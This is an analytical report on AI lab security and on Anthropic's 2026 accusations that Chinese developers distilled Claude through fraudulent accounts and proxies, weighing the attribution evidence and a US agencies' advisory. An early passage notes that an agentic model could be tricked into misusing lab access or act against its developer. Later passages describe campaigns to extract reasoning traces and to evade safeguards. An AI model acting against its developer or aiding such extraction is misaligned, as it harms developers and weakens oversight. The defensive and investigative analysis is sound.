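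Anthropic asked the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence to study what security highly agentic models would need. These models carry out long tasks on their own, using other software. Inside a lab, such a model may have access to code and weights, so an attacker who tricked it could use it much like a bribed employee. It might also act against its developer's wishes without an attacker. The study would improve security only if someone acted on it, and the technology may have changed by the time it is published.

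The Action Plan did not commission that study, but it did call for research into controlling AI systems. In January 2026 CAISI asked the public for advice on securing AI agents, especially those that organisations deploy. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical development work by January 2027, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by employees and models.

### Anthropic's response and the bills in Congress

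Anthropic welcomed the Action Plan on the day it appeared, praising its attention to "security coordination" and asking for continued investment in CAISI. It wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its submission. That is a generous description of the plan's approach to lab security, since the White House at least partly took up threat-sharing, intelligence on rivals and data-centre standards but passed over several of the more specific requests. Anthropic did not object to those omissions. It instead criticised the lack of rules on transparency and the administration's decision to allow sales of an Nvidia chip to China.

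Congress has since considered related measures. In August 2026 two senators, the Republican Jon Husted and the Democrat Mark Warner, introduced four bills on export controls, Chinese AI and espionage, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026):

- The China AI Power Report Act would require a yearly assessment of China's AI for three years, including its chips, its models and its attempts to acquire intellectual property illicitly.
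- A second bill would give prosecutors ten years instead of five to bring cases under the main export-control law.
- The ADVERSARIES Act would order a review of whether American affiliates of companies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of restricted foreign organisations, can obtain products that their parent companies cannot.
- The BIS STRENGTH Act would let the Commerce Department's export-control bureau employ up to 25 outside specialists at a time, each for up to five years.

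The yearly assessment resembles Anthropic's request for more intelligence on rivals. The other bills would help enforce export controls, and none of the four would directly improve a lab's defences. All four had companion bills in the House when the senators introduced them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved its version of the China AI Power Report Act 47–0 in January, but none of the bills was yet law.

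### Objections

One objection is that taxpayers would pay to protect private property. A company with Anthropic's computing budget can afford guards and security engineers. Anthropic answers in the submission that a stolen model would damage the country's export controls as well as the company. That justifies some public help, particularly with information that only the government has, but does not settle how the costs should be shared. Anthropic gave no cost estimate for its eight recommendations. IFP proposed a clearer bargain, in which the government would speed up permits and financing for data centres and demand strong security in return.

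Secrecy is a harder problem because labs have good reason not to publish their defences, and classified cooperation would add material that outside researchers could not see. A lab could then claim to be secure based on evidence that no independent expert was free to discuss. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. The company publishes reports on its models' risks, discloses where it has removed material, and in some cases must give outside reviewers a nearly complete version. Those reviewers may criticise Anthropic publicly but may not reveal national security information. Outside review can therefore test the company's reasoning better than it can test a classified partnership.

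Closer ties could also let intelligence agencies see what people do with AI. Anthropic's proposed channels would carry reports of "malicious use of models" as well as technical warnings, and those reports can come from customers' conversations. The submission suggests no limits on how agencies could use them. A lab that depends on an agency's warnings may also find it harder to refuse that agency's requests. Cooperation is already difficult for Anthropic because the Pentagon has designated it a supply-chain risk, which restricts its defence business and makes it harder to share secrets with the company.

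Critics object that voluntary standards leave each lab to decide how much security is enough. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that Anthropic now promises to make a good argument for safety and also decides what counts as one. He notes that the company's public goals are not firm commitments. The Institute for Security and Technology would still leave the choice to the labs, but it wants the government to help make SL5 available and to consider relaxing competition law so that labs can solve shared security problems together.

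Anthropic argues that strict limits on one developer could let less careful rivals set the pace of AI development. It therefore favours having outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all leading developers, probably through national regulation. In its June 2026 policy framework, Anthropic proposed rules for companies that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The proposal goes further than the incentives Anthropic requested in March 2025, and would apply equally to Anthropic and its largest American competitors.

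## Anthropic's accusations against Chinese developers in 2026

Anthropic has been much more specific about distillation than about espionage. Between February and September 2026 it named seven Chinese developers, counted the exchanges it attributed to them and described what it thought they wanted from Claude. It could do this because every request reaches its servers under some account. But Anthropic has to infer who was behind the accounts, and it cannot see what happens to the answers after it sends them.

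### February: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax

In February, Anthropic said three companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges. It gave no dates for any of the campaigns.

Anthropic attributed most of the traffic, over 13 million exchanges, to MiniMax. These exchanges focused on writing software and on getting a model to use and coordinate other programs. Anthropic noticed the campaign while it was under way, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new version within 24 hours.

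Moonshot accounted for over 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts. It used several types of account, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. Moonshot first targeted coding, data analysis, image interpretation and computer use, and later concentrated on Claude's reasoning traces.

DeepSeek was the best known of the three companies but had the fewest exchanges, just over 150,000, or about 1 per cent of their combined total. Some of its requests used Claude as a reward model, and others were meant to produce reasoning traces. Anthropic also found requests for "censorship-safe" replies to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. It thought DeepSeek probably wanted these replies to train its own models to steer conversations away from forbidden subjects.

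### June: Alibaba

In its letter to Senators Scott and Warren, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June, as Freifeld reported. Anthropic called this "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date", according to Quartz (2026).

The operators mainly targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, or planning for long tasks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, Anthropic told the senators that the campaign took place after a White House memo on foreign distillation. In the April memo, the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised to share intelligence about such distillation with American labs. Alibaba had no comment, and an Anthropic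 spokesperson declined to discuss specifics.

Anthropic also warned that distillation could help China reach the capabilities of Mythos Preview sooner, but it did not claim that anyone had distilled Mythos itself. In September it reported that every campaign it had detected since February targeted models on general sale, and that it had seen no attempts against Mythos.

### September: seven developers

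The September report gives totals for five of the seven developers it accuses.

Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic said the campaign's main purpose was to collect reasoning traces from two versions of Claude Opus, and that Alibaba used these traces to help train three generations of its Qwen models. Like engineers elsewhere, Alibaba's staff also used Claude to build internal software, in this case for developing AI, including practice environments for reinforcement learning. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another group.

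Zhipu allegedly relied heavily on Claude as an editor, collecting Claude's reasoning traces and then having Claude clean them up for training Zhipu's GLM models. It also had Claude grade answers, filter training data and write tasks with solutions and tests. Before the release of GLM 5.3, Zhipu's researchers built hacking exercises from public lists of software flaws, had another American lab's best model solve them, and used Claude mostly to grade the results. They had first tried Anthropic's Fable but gave up because its safeguards spoiled the results, according to Anthropic.

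Xiaomi saved its customers' conversations and coding sessions with its MiMo models and replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suggests that Xiaomi may have offered one of these models for free, and then extended the offer, to attract foreign programmers whose requests it could reuse. As evidence, Anthropic notes that most of the traffic to Claude began just as the free period was ending. The timing fits this theory, but companies often give away new products to win customers, and Xiaomi could have decided only later to reuse the requests.

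Anthropic gave no totals for SenseTime or MiniMax. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. It also used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to MiniMax.

The proxy service sells access only to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic concludes from this that MiniMax created the service to collect exchanges for training, but the narrow selection is weak evidence of that purpose. Reselling American models in a country where they are not officially available can be a business in itself, and customers who want a Chinese model don't need a proxy to get one.

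| Company | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Disclosed in February** | | | | |
| DeepSeek | Not given | Over 150,000 | Not given separately | Reasoning traces, grading, censorship-safe answers |
| Moonshot | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds | Coding, tool use, computer use, images; later reasoning traces |
| MiniMax | Not given | Over 13 million | Not given separately | Coding, tool use |
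| **Disclosed in June** | | | | |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 | Software engineering, agentic reasoning |
| **Disclosed in September** | | | | |
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one of two main groups | Reasoning traces for Qwen; AI research |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in the network that relayed customers' requests | Reasoning traces; answering its own customers |
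| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Reasoning traces; answering its own customers |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days | Cleaning reasoning traces, grading, writing tasks |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | Turning its customers' sessions into training data |
| SenseTime | Not given | Not given | Not given | Buying transcripts; writing distillation software |
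| MiniMax | Not given | Not given | Not given | Collecting exchanges through its own proxy service |

### Customers who were talking to Claude

According to the September report, Moonshot and DeepSeek used Claude to answer some of their own customers. Moonshot allegedly took questions that customers thought they were sending to its Kimi model, passed them to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training.

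In one ten-day period Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in this way, through a network of accounts that mostly appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. At that rate it would have relayed about 2.8 million requests from May to July, or 12 per cent of the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to it. So unless those ten days were unusually quiet, most of those exchanges were not relayed in this way.

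DeepSeek was more selective. It looked for people who used its models through certain programming tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code, and relayed some of their requests to Claude Opus. Anthropic did not say how many requests DeepSeek relayed.

This arrangement is useful to a developer because requests from working programmers are the kind of problem it wants its model to handle, and they are hard to invent in large numbers. The customer also gets an answer from a strong model and may credit Kimi or DeepSeek with it. A company short of chips could also use Claude to meet demand, although Anthropic does not suggest this as a motive.

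Customers could help test the allegation, because they still have many of the answers they received, with dates. They could compare these with Claude's and the Chinese models' answers to the same questions. The comparison would be imperfect, because a model trained on Claude's answers may write like Claude.

The customers had agreed to send their data to a Chinese company. If Anthropic is right, the data then went through a proxy service to an American company. If the proxy's operator sold copies, people whom neither the customers nor Moonshot could identify may also have received them.

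Some of the data was extremely sensitive. One Moonshot user, whom Anthropic judged probably affiliated with China's army, uploaded surveillance records about one person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. The records came from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some outside military facilities. An engineer at a large state-owned enterprise revealed internal code and working login details from several major Chinese companies.

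DeepSeek relayed material from someone handling data for an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry, including working login details for a government database. It also relayed the work of engineers building a system for a Chinese city's police. Their tool used national identity numbers to compare people's movements with police records, and the people in those records had not chosen to use any AI model.

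Xiaomi also exposed its customers' data by replaying their saved sessions, although it did not use Claude to answer them. The sessions contained names, contact details and company information from hundreds of users in at least a dozen languages. Anthropic had no indication that any of these users were American, though many of the sessions came through services that Americans and Europeans commonly use to access different models.

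Anthropic thinks these practices are probably inconsistent with privacy laws and the developers' own terms of service, but does not name a specific law. It does not know whether Moonshot told its customers. The allegation drew attention in China, where Caixin ran the headline *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), about Chinese models leaking Chinese users' data to Anthropic.

Anthropic's role also raises a privacy question, because its detailed descriptions show that it closely examined relayed conversations written by people who had never knowingly dealt with the company. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from the cases in its report with authorities "where appropriate", but does not say whether this included what Chinese and Russian officials had typed into Kimi and DeepSeek.

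### How Anthropic identifies a developer

To accuse a company of unauthorised distillation, Anthropic has to establish that many accounts are connected, that the company was using them, and that it wanted the answers to train its own models. Evidence for one of these points often doesn't support the others. In February, Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in its attributions to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and gave its fullest account of how it had made them.

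To identify who ran the accounts, Anthropic began with network addresses. Each request comes from an IP address, a number that identifies a connection to the internet. If hundreds of accounts use the same few addresses, one operator probably controls them, and if an address belongs to a company's office network, the request probably came from that office. But a proxy service replaces its customers' addresses with its own. The accounts allegedly run by Alibaba used home internet connections, so their requests looked like those of private individuals. Alibaba also rents out servers to other businesses, so an address registered to it may belong to a customer of its cloud service.

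Request metadata is the information that accompanies a request apart from its text, such as the time and the software that sent it. Anthropic used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and to match Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, but it has not said which metadata it used. This is the best evidence it has described for those two companies, because it identifies people rather than machines. It does not establish what those people were doing, since an engineer in Beijing may use Claude for everyday programming, with or without an employer's approval. The NSA, CISA and FBI also report that some intermediaries automatically obscure the metadata of the users whose requests they forward, which can prevent this kind of tracing.

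Several of DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, which suggests that one buyer paid for them all. However, when the buyer is a proxy service, the payment can be traced only to the reseller, and when the card is stolen, only to the card's owner.

Anthropic also used timing as evidence. DeepSeek's accounts sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns, as they would if one program were dividing a large job among them. Anthropic compared the dates of MiniMax's activity with the company's public plans for new products. A match makes sense if MiniMax was preparing training data for a launch, but AI companies release models so often that a busy period will usually fall shortly before some company's launch. The quick switch to Anthropic's new model is weaker evidence than it seems, because ordinary customers also switch when a better version comes out. Dates are most useful for checking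 an attribution Anthropic has already made by other means.

In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors and behaviour on their own systems. This would be the closest thing to an independent check if those companies had identified the developer from their own records. They may instead have relied on technical indicators that Anthropic shares with other labs and cloud providers. A partner that finds accounts from Anthropic's list on its own systems has confirmed that the accounts exist, but not who controls them. Anthropic has not named the partners or said which campaigns they corroborated.

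Anthropic has to infer the purpose of the traffic mainly from the requests. Its example is a prompt instructing Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete reasoning. Anyone might write such a prompt once, but Anthropic becomes suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all directed at the same narrow skill.

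Large numbers of similar requests can also be innocent. An insurer that uses Claude to read claims will send the same instructions all day, and so will a researcher testing how well Claude reasons. Erik Cambria, a professor of AI at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, told CNBC that "the boundary between legitimate use and adversarial exploitation is often blurry", TechInformed reported. Repetition is more suspicious when the sender also uses false identities, which an insurer has no need to do. Concealment alone is less suspicious, because anyone in China who wants to use Claude has to hide their location.

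Some of the September cases involve better evidence of purpose. If SenseTime's engineers asked Claude to write distillation software and supervise training runs, Anthropic did not have to guess from patterns what they were doing. Anthropic also reports that Zhipu's employees switched to other models "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker", which it could hardly know unless they had put their reasons in writing. Anyone able to read such material could settle the question of purpose.

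### What Anthropic has published

Few people outside Anthropic can verify its accusations against Chinese developers. The company has published totals, approximate numbers of accounts, the versions of Claude involved, the skills each developer sought and a few sample prompts. It has not published the account records, network addresses, payment data or software that its attributions depend on. It also has not said how often its detection systems wrongly flag ordinary customers as distillers, which would help outsiders judge the totals.

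Anthropic shares more identifying details about other kinds of misuse in the same September report. For a network of fake dating apps, it lists web domains, a network address and the apps' names, so that other companies can look for them in their own records. It gives no such list for the distillation cases.

Anthropic has good reasons to be careful about what it publishes. A developer that learned how it was detected would avoid leaving the same clues again, and the records contain data about customers whose accounts or conversations others had misused. Anthropic did give technical indicators to other AI labs, cloud providers and authorities. But those labs also compete with the accused developers, so sharing evidence with them is a poor substitute for showing it to someone neutral. In February Anthropic wrote that it was publishing its findings to "make the evidence available to everyone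 with a stake in the outcome", but it gave the general public mostly its conclusions.

Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, told the news site Rest of World that one possible reason for Anthropic's February disclosure was to build a case against letting Chinese companies acquire more chips. He pointed out that the disclosure coincided with a debate in Washington about chip exports.

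Since Anthropic accused the seven developers, the three US security agencies have accused five of them of the same conduct, and China's commerce ministry, according to Caixin, has dismissed American officials' charges as having no basis in fact or law.

### Why the totals are hard to compare

The September figures add up to about 190 million exchanges, but this total is misleading. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) rounds it up to nearly 200 million and misleadingly describes the exchanges as used to copy Claude.

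Moonshot's September total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but it covers three months rather than two weeks. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot about 250,000. Anthropic may have measured an unusually busy fortnight, so the figures don't show that DeepSeek kept up that pace all summer.

Comparisons over time are also difficult. At its July rate, DeepSeek needed about four hours to reach the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic had reported in February. Anthropic gave no dates for the campaigns it reported in February, so nobody outside the company can tell how much DeepSeek's activity had grown. Anthropic may also have become better at detecting it.

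The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap, because the letter's count runs to 5 June and the later one starts in May. If the letter's count was complete, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges must have occurred in the eight weeks from 6 June to the end of July. That is about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the daily average in the letter. The published figures don't show whether Alibaba greatly increased its activity after Anthropic complained to the Senate or Anthropic later traced more of the spring's traffic to Alibaba.

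Some of the accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February Anthropic described a single proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic has to sort individual requests to count one company's exchanges in such a network, and it has not explained how it does this. If it assigned whole accounts to companies instead, its count for one company would include other companies' exchanges and requests unrelated to distillation.

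The largest difficulty is that the exchanges served different purposes. Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges to Zhipu in ten days of June, most of them for cleaning material that Zhipu had already collected. Cleaning may improve a training example but does not add one, so a single example can account for several exchanges. Alibaba's total may likewise include engineers' requests for help with their software, and Moonshot's and DeepSeek's may include customer questions that nobody used for training. Even the exchanges that developers did collect vary greatly in size. One may be a short answer, and another may be a step in a long programming session in which each request repeats much of the previous one.

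The totals leave out other distillation entirely. When SenseTime bought transcripts from a vendor, other users had made the original requests, so Anthropic had no reason to count them as SenseTime's. Anthropic also cannot count campaigns it has not detected.

Numbers of accounts reveal more about how operators hide than about how much they take, as two campaigns illustrate:

- **Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June.** Over 45 days, 28.8 million exchanges come to 640,000 a day. Divided among 25,000 accounts, that is about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 per account per day.
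- **Xiaomi, March and April.** Over 20 days, 400,000 exchanges come to 20,000 a day. Divided among 1,500 accounts, that is about 270 exchanges per account, or 13 per account per day.

Alibaba's daily traffic was 32 times Xiaomi's, but its accounts each sent only about twice as many requests on average. One person could easily send Claude 26 requests in an afternoon. Active accounts probably averaged more, since operators replace accounts as Anthropic bans them and few would have lasted the whole 45 days. Even so, many accounts might have looked ordinary if Anthropic had examined them individually, which is why it searches for groups of accounts that act together.

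On the busiest day that Anthropic described in September, Alibaba's operators sent nearly 3 million requests through just over 3,500 accounts, or about 850 each. That is far more than a person could type, but an automated programming tool could send that many because it makes a new request at almost every step. The operators had apparently put much more traffic through each account than before, so anyone counting only accounts would have thought the campaign was shrinking.

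## Who else has evidence, and what the accused say

Evidence about distillation is independent if it comes from someone who has their own data and nothing to gain from the answer. Few sources meet both conditions. OpenAI and Google keep their own server records, but they compete with the companies they complain about. American security agencies can collect intelligence that no company has, but they serve a government that wants to keep its lead in AI. University researchers have less at stake, but they usually see only the finished models. The accused developers could resolve most of the question with their own training records, but they have the most to lose by releasing them.

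Amazon and Google both sell Claude through their cloud services and can see some of the traffic, but they are not neutral witnesses, because both have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

### The joint advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu) of distilling American models since at least late 2024. The agencies listed 12 American models that DeepSeek had allegedly used and 18 that Moonshot had allegedly used. The listed models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

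Some of what the agencies describe is hard to see from a lab's servers. They report that the developers' software switches to another route when a lab blocks one, and tests whether the lab has tampered with the model's answers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that the developers choose routes partly by price, and that StepFun spread its sessions over a pool of employees' accounts. A lab could infer the switching from its own records, but it would not normally see a customer comparing prices between suppliers. The agencies may have had intelligence from inside the companies, or help from someone who ran such a system.

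Other details match what Anthropic had published in February, including MiniMax's switch to a new version of Claude within 24 hours and a DeepSeek prompt that asked a model to imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. If the agencies took these details from Anthropic, the match doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's account. The agencies had reason to use the labs' records, because in a June memorandum the president had instructed government agencies to form partnerships with AI companies against distillation, according to Caixin Global. The published allegations include no account records or intercepted messages, so readers cannot tell which ones are based on intelligence rather than on a lab's claims.

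The government also had its own interests. When the White House first accused China of industrial-scale distillation in April, President Trump was about to visit Beijing to seek economic concessions (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is a poor guide to how much a company depends on distillation. The agencies refer to billions of tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure text. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, so ten billion would be less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the total. A small amount of good data can matter a lot in the last stages of training, but the agencies would have to compare models trained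 with and without it to know how much.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek had already said in its technical report that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. The agencies' criticism is fair when applied to people who quoted the number as the price of a frontier model, but it is not evidence of distillation.

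The agencies' most serious claim about Beijing is that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) pointed out that this alleges awareness, not direction. American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 per cent. SecureWorld found no direct evidence of state coordination in the advisory. Awareness would not be surprising, since Anthropic's accusations had been in the news for more than six months. It would matter more if officials had known in 2024, before the public did, but the agencies do not say when officials became aware.

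### Models that came out too late

The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled all 12 models on its list to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, before several of the 12 existed, so it could not have trained either one on those models' answers.

DeepSeek later released updated versions of both models under similar names. They remove some of the difficulty:

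| American model on the list | Released | First R1 or V3 version released after it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | V3, 26 December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324, 24 March 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
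| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, 1 December 2025 |

Every American model in the table was therefore followed by a Chinese model that could have been trained on its answers, though some of the gaps between releases are implausibly short. DeepSeek would have had six days to collect answers from Claude Sonnet 4, train on them and test the result before it released R1-0528. It would have had more time to use them for V3.1.

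However, the explanation does not fit the agencies' wording. They describe R1 as a model "released in early 2025", which is the original version, and they date the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, too late to count as mid-2025. No later version of R1 could have used it or GPT-5 either, because R1-0528 was the last update before DeepSeek moved its reasoning features into the V3 line.

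The agencies probably had a list of models that DeepSeek had used over a year or more, and listed them all under the names of DeepSeek's two best-known products. That would be careless drafting rather than invention, since DeepSeek may well have sent requests to every model on the list. But the advisory would then be unreliable about which answers went into which DeepSeek model. Of the 12 models listed, the original R1 could have drawn only on the older OpenAI ones.

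Other entries also suggest that nobody checked the list closely. The agencies say that MiniMax used Gemini 3 Pro to improve M2 in late 2025, but M2 came out about three weeks before Gemini 3 Pro. M2.1, which followed in December, could have benefited. The 18 models listed for Moonshot include both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, which are two names for the same Google model. They also include GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets anyone run the model and use its answers, so Moonshot didn't need a false account to do either.

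### How the advisory compares with Anthropic's account

Five companies appear on both lists. The agencies add StepFun, which they accuse of distilling four versions of Claude and five of GPT between late 2025 and early 2026. StepFun's inclusion is the best evidence that the agencies did more than repeat Anthropic's publications, although Anthropic or OpenAI may have told them about it privately. The advisory doesn't name Xiaomi or SenseTime, but that doesn't clear them, because the agencies did not claim to have named everyone.

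Even when the agencies and Anthropic name the same company, their allegations often concern different events. The agencies date Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, while Anthropic's counts for Alibaba cover April to July 2026. Both could be right, but neither confirms the other. The agencies also don't check Anthropic's totals. They attribute "millions of exchanges" to all six companies together, which is too vague to test the count for any one company.

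The accounts of Zhipu agree more closely. Anthropic described a campaign against Claude Opus 4.8 in June, and another in which Zhipu also used the best model of an unnamed American competitor. The agencies accuse Zhipu of distilling Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026. So Anthropic and the agencies are probably describing some of the same activity, perhaps from the same records.

The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3, its largest model. Kratsios had already made this accusation for the White House in July (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Anthropic's September report doesn't support the accusation and appears to conflict with it. Anthropic wrote that only one of its misuse cases, a distillation case, involved Fable or a Mythos-class model. The attempt on Fable that the report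 describes was by Zhipu, which abandoned it. The report's account of Moonshot names only Opus.

K3's timing does not rule the claim out. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Fable became unavailable on 12 June, two days after Anthropic's letter to the Senate. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July, so it could have collected Fable's answers before the withdrawal and used them in the final weeks of training, when developers need much less data than at the start. According to AsiaOne's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model* (2026), Moonshot claimed that K3's performance approached Fable's, but two models can score alike without one having learned from the other.

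Both accounts could be true. Moonshot may have bought transcripts of Fable's answers from a reseller, in which case Anthropic would have recorded the requests under someone else's accounts. The agencies may have had intelligence about the extraction that Anthropic lacked. Or Anthropic may have left the case out of its report, which describes only selected examples, although its statement that just one case involved Fable makes this less likely. For now, the claim about K3 rests on the government's word, and Anthropic, whose model Moonshot allegedly used, has not publicly backed it.

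### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI complained about DeepSeek before Anthropic did. In January 2025 it said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had noticed large amounts of data being taken through OpenAI's API in the autumn of 2024 by people it believed were connected to DeepSeek. These dates fit the original V3 and R1, but most of the items on the agencies' list do not.

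On 12 February 2026, eleven days before Anthropic's first accusations, OpenAI sent a memo to the House committee on competition with China. OpenAI reported that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek employees had developed software to collect American models' answers automatically. Most of the hostile activity OpenAI saw came from China and a little from Russia, according to Caixin Global.

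OpenAI has its own servers, so its memo is a second observation of DeepSeek, separate from Anthropic's. But OpenAI also has an interest in the matter, since it competes with DeepSeek and was addressing politicians who could act against DeepSeek. Like Anthropic, it did not publish the records behind its claims. Still, two interested companies reporting the same behaviour from separate data are more convincing than one, particularly as OpenAI reported it first. The memo has little bearing on Anthropic's cases against Alibaba, Xiaomi or SenseTime.

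Google's threat intelligence group also reported on distillation that February. In one campaign, someone sent Gemini more than 100,000 prompts designed to make it reveal its full reasoning. The prompts covered many kinds of task, and Google thought the sender wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said it had recognised the campaign as it happened and protected the reasoning traces.

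Google did not name the sender. It attributed such attempts to private companies and researchers around the world, and said it had not seen such attacks from the government-backed hacking groups it tracks. Its report supports Anthropic's description of the method, since both companies saw people trying to extract reasoning traces on a large scale, but it gives no evidence against a particular Chinese developer.

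Later accounts have blurred this difference. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said that all major American AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of such attacks. He described R1 as the product of the first widely publicised attack and cited OpenAI's letter. Testimony like this can give politicians the impression that there is more evidence when they are hearing the same company's claim repeated by someone else.

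### The market in accounts

The trade in access to American models is easier for outsiders to study, because resellers have to advertise. Zilan Qian has examined it for ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology. Research on the sellers can confirm without any lab's records that the route Anthropic describes exists. It is less useful for identifying the large customers and learning what they do with the models' answers.

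SecureWorld reports that transfer stations charge a fraction of the official price. Stolen cards would explain some of the discount, and so would shared subscriptions. An individual subscription has a fixed monthly price, and a heavy user can get far more use from it than the same money would buy through the API. If a $200 subscription allows use that would cost $2,000 at API prices, a reseller that divides it among ten customers at $30 each makes a profit, and each customer pays 15 per cent of the API price.

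Low prices attract people who have no interest in training a model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an academic audit of unofficial resellers, identified 17 that had supplied models for 187 research papers. Its researchers had their own data and no obvious stake in the dispute between Anthropic and its competitors. Their count shows that even heavy traffic through a proxy can come from scientists running experiments.

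The audit also found that customers often did not get the model they had paid for. Resellers' answers failed to match the advertised model's characteristic behaviour in nearly half of the tests that compared them. A developer that buys "Claude" transcripts on this market may therefore be getting a cheaper model's answers. This problem does not affect Anthropic's count of exchanges, which covers requests that reached Claude. But an outsider who finds a transcript for sale cannot treat its label as proof of which model produced it.

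### Traces in the finished models

Researchers can look for signs of a teacher model in the student's writing, because language models have habits, such as favourite phrases and ways of laying out an answer. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun and colleagues gave five chat models the same prompts and trained a classifier to recognise which model had written each reply. It was right 97 per cent of the time. They also found that two models became much harder to tell apart after training on the same machine-written examples, as one would expect if students pick up a teacher's habits.

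Copyleaks, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, applied this idea to DeepSeek in March 2025. Its classifiers assigned 74 per cent of R1's texts to OpenAI. This result is consistent with distillation, but the resemblance might have another cause. The test also cannot rule out distillation when it finds no match. It matched almost none of the texts by Microsoft's Phi-4 to any other developer, although Microsoft has said that it trained Phi-4 largely on synthetic data, with OpenAI's GPT-4o among the sources.

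In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025), Lee and colleagues, some of them at Chinese institutions, used prompts designed to break through a model's training and get it to contradict itself about its name, developer or origin. Models from Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek gave the most suspicious answers, while Claude and Doubao, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, gave almost none. The study is arguably more independent than the labs' reports, but it predates the campaigns that Anthropic described in 2026.

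Users have made similar discoveries by accident. In December 2024 they noticed that DeepSeek's V3 often called itself ChatGPT, and people have since posted answers in which Qwen and Kimi models identified themselves as Claude. These answers don't prove distillation, because a language model has no memory of its training and no special knowledge of who built it. When asked for its name, it produces a likely continuation of the conversation. Unless its developer has trained it to give the right answer, that continuation depends on the text in its training data.

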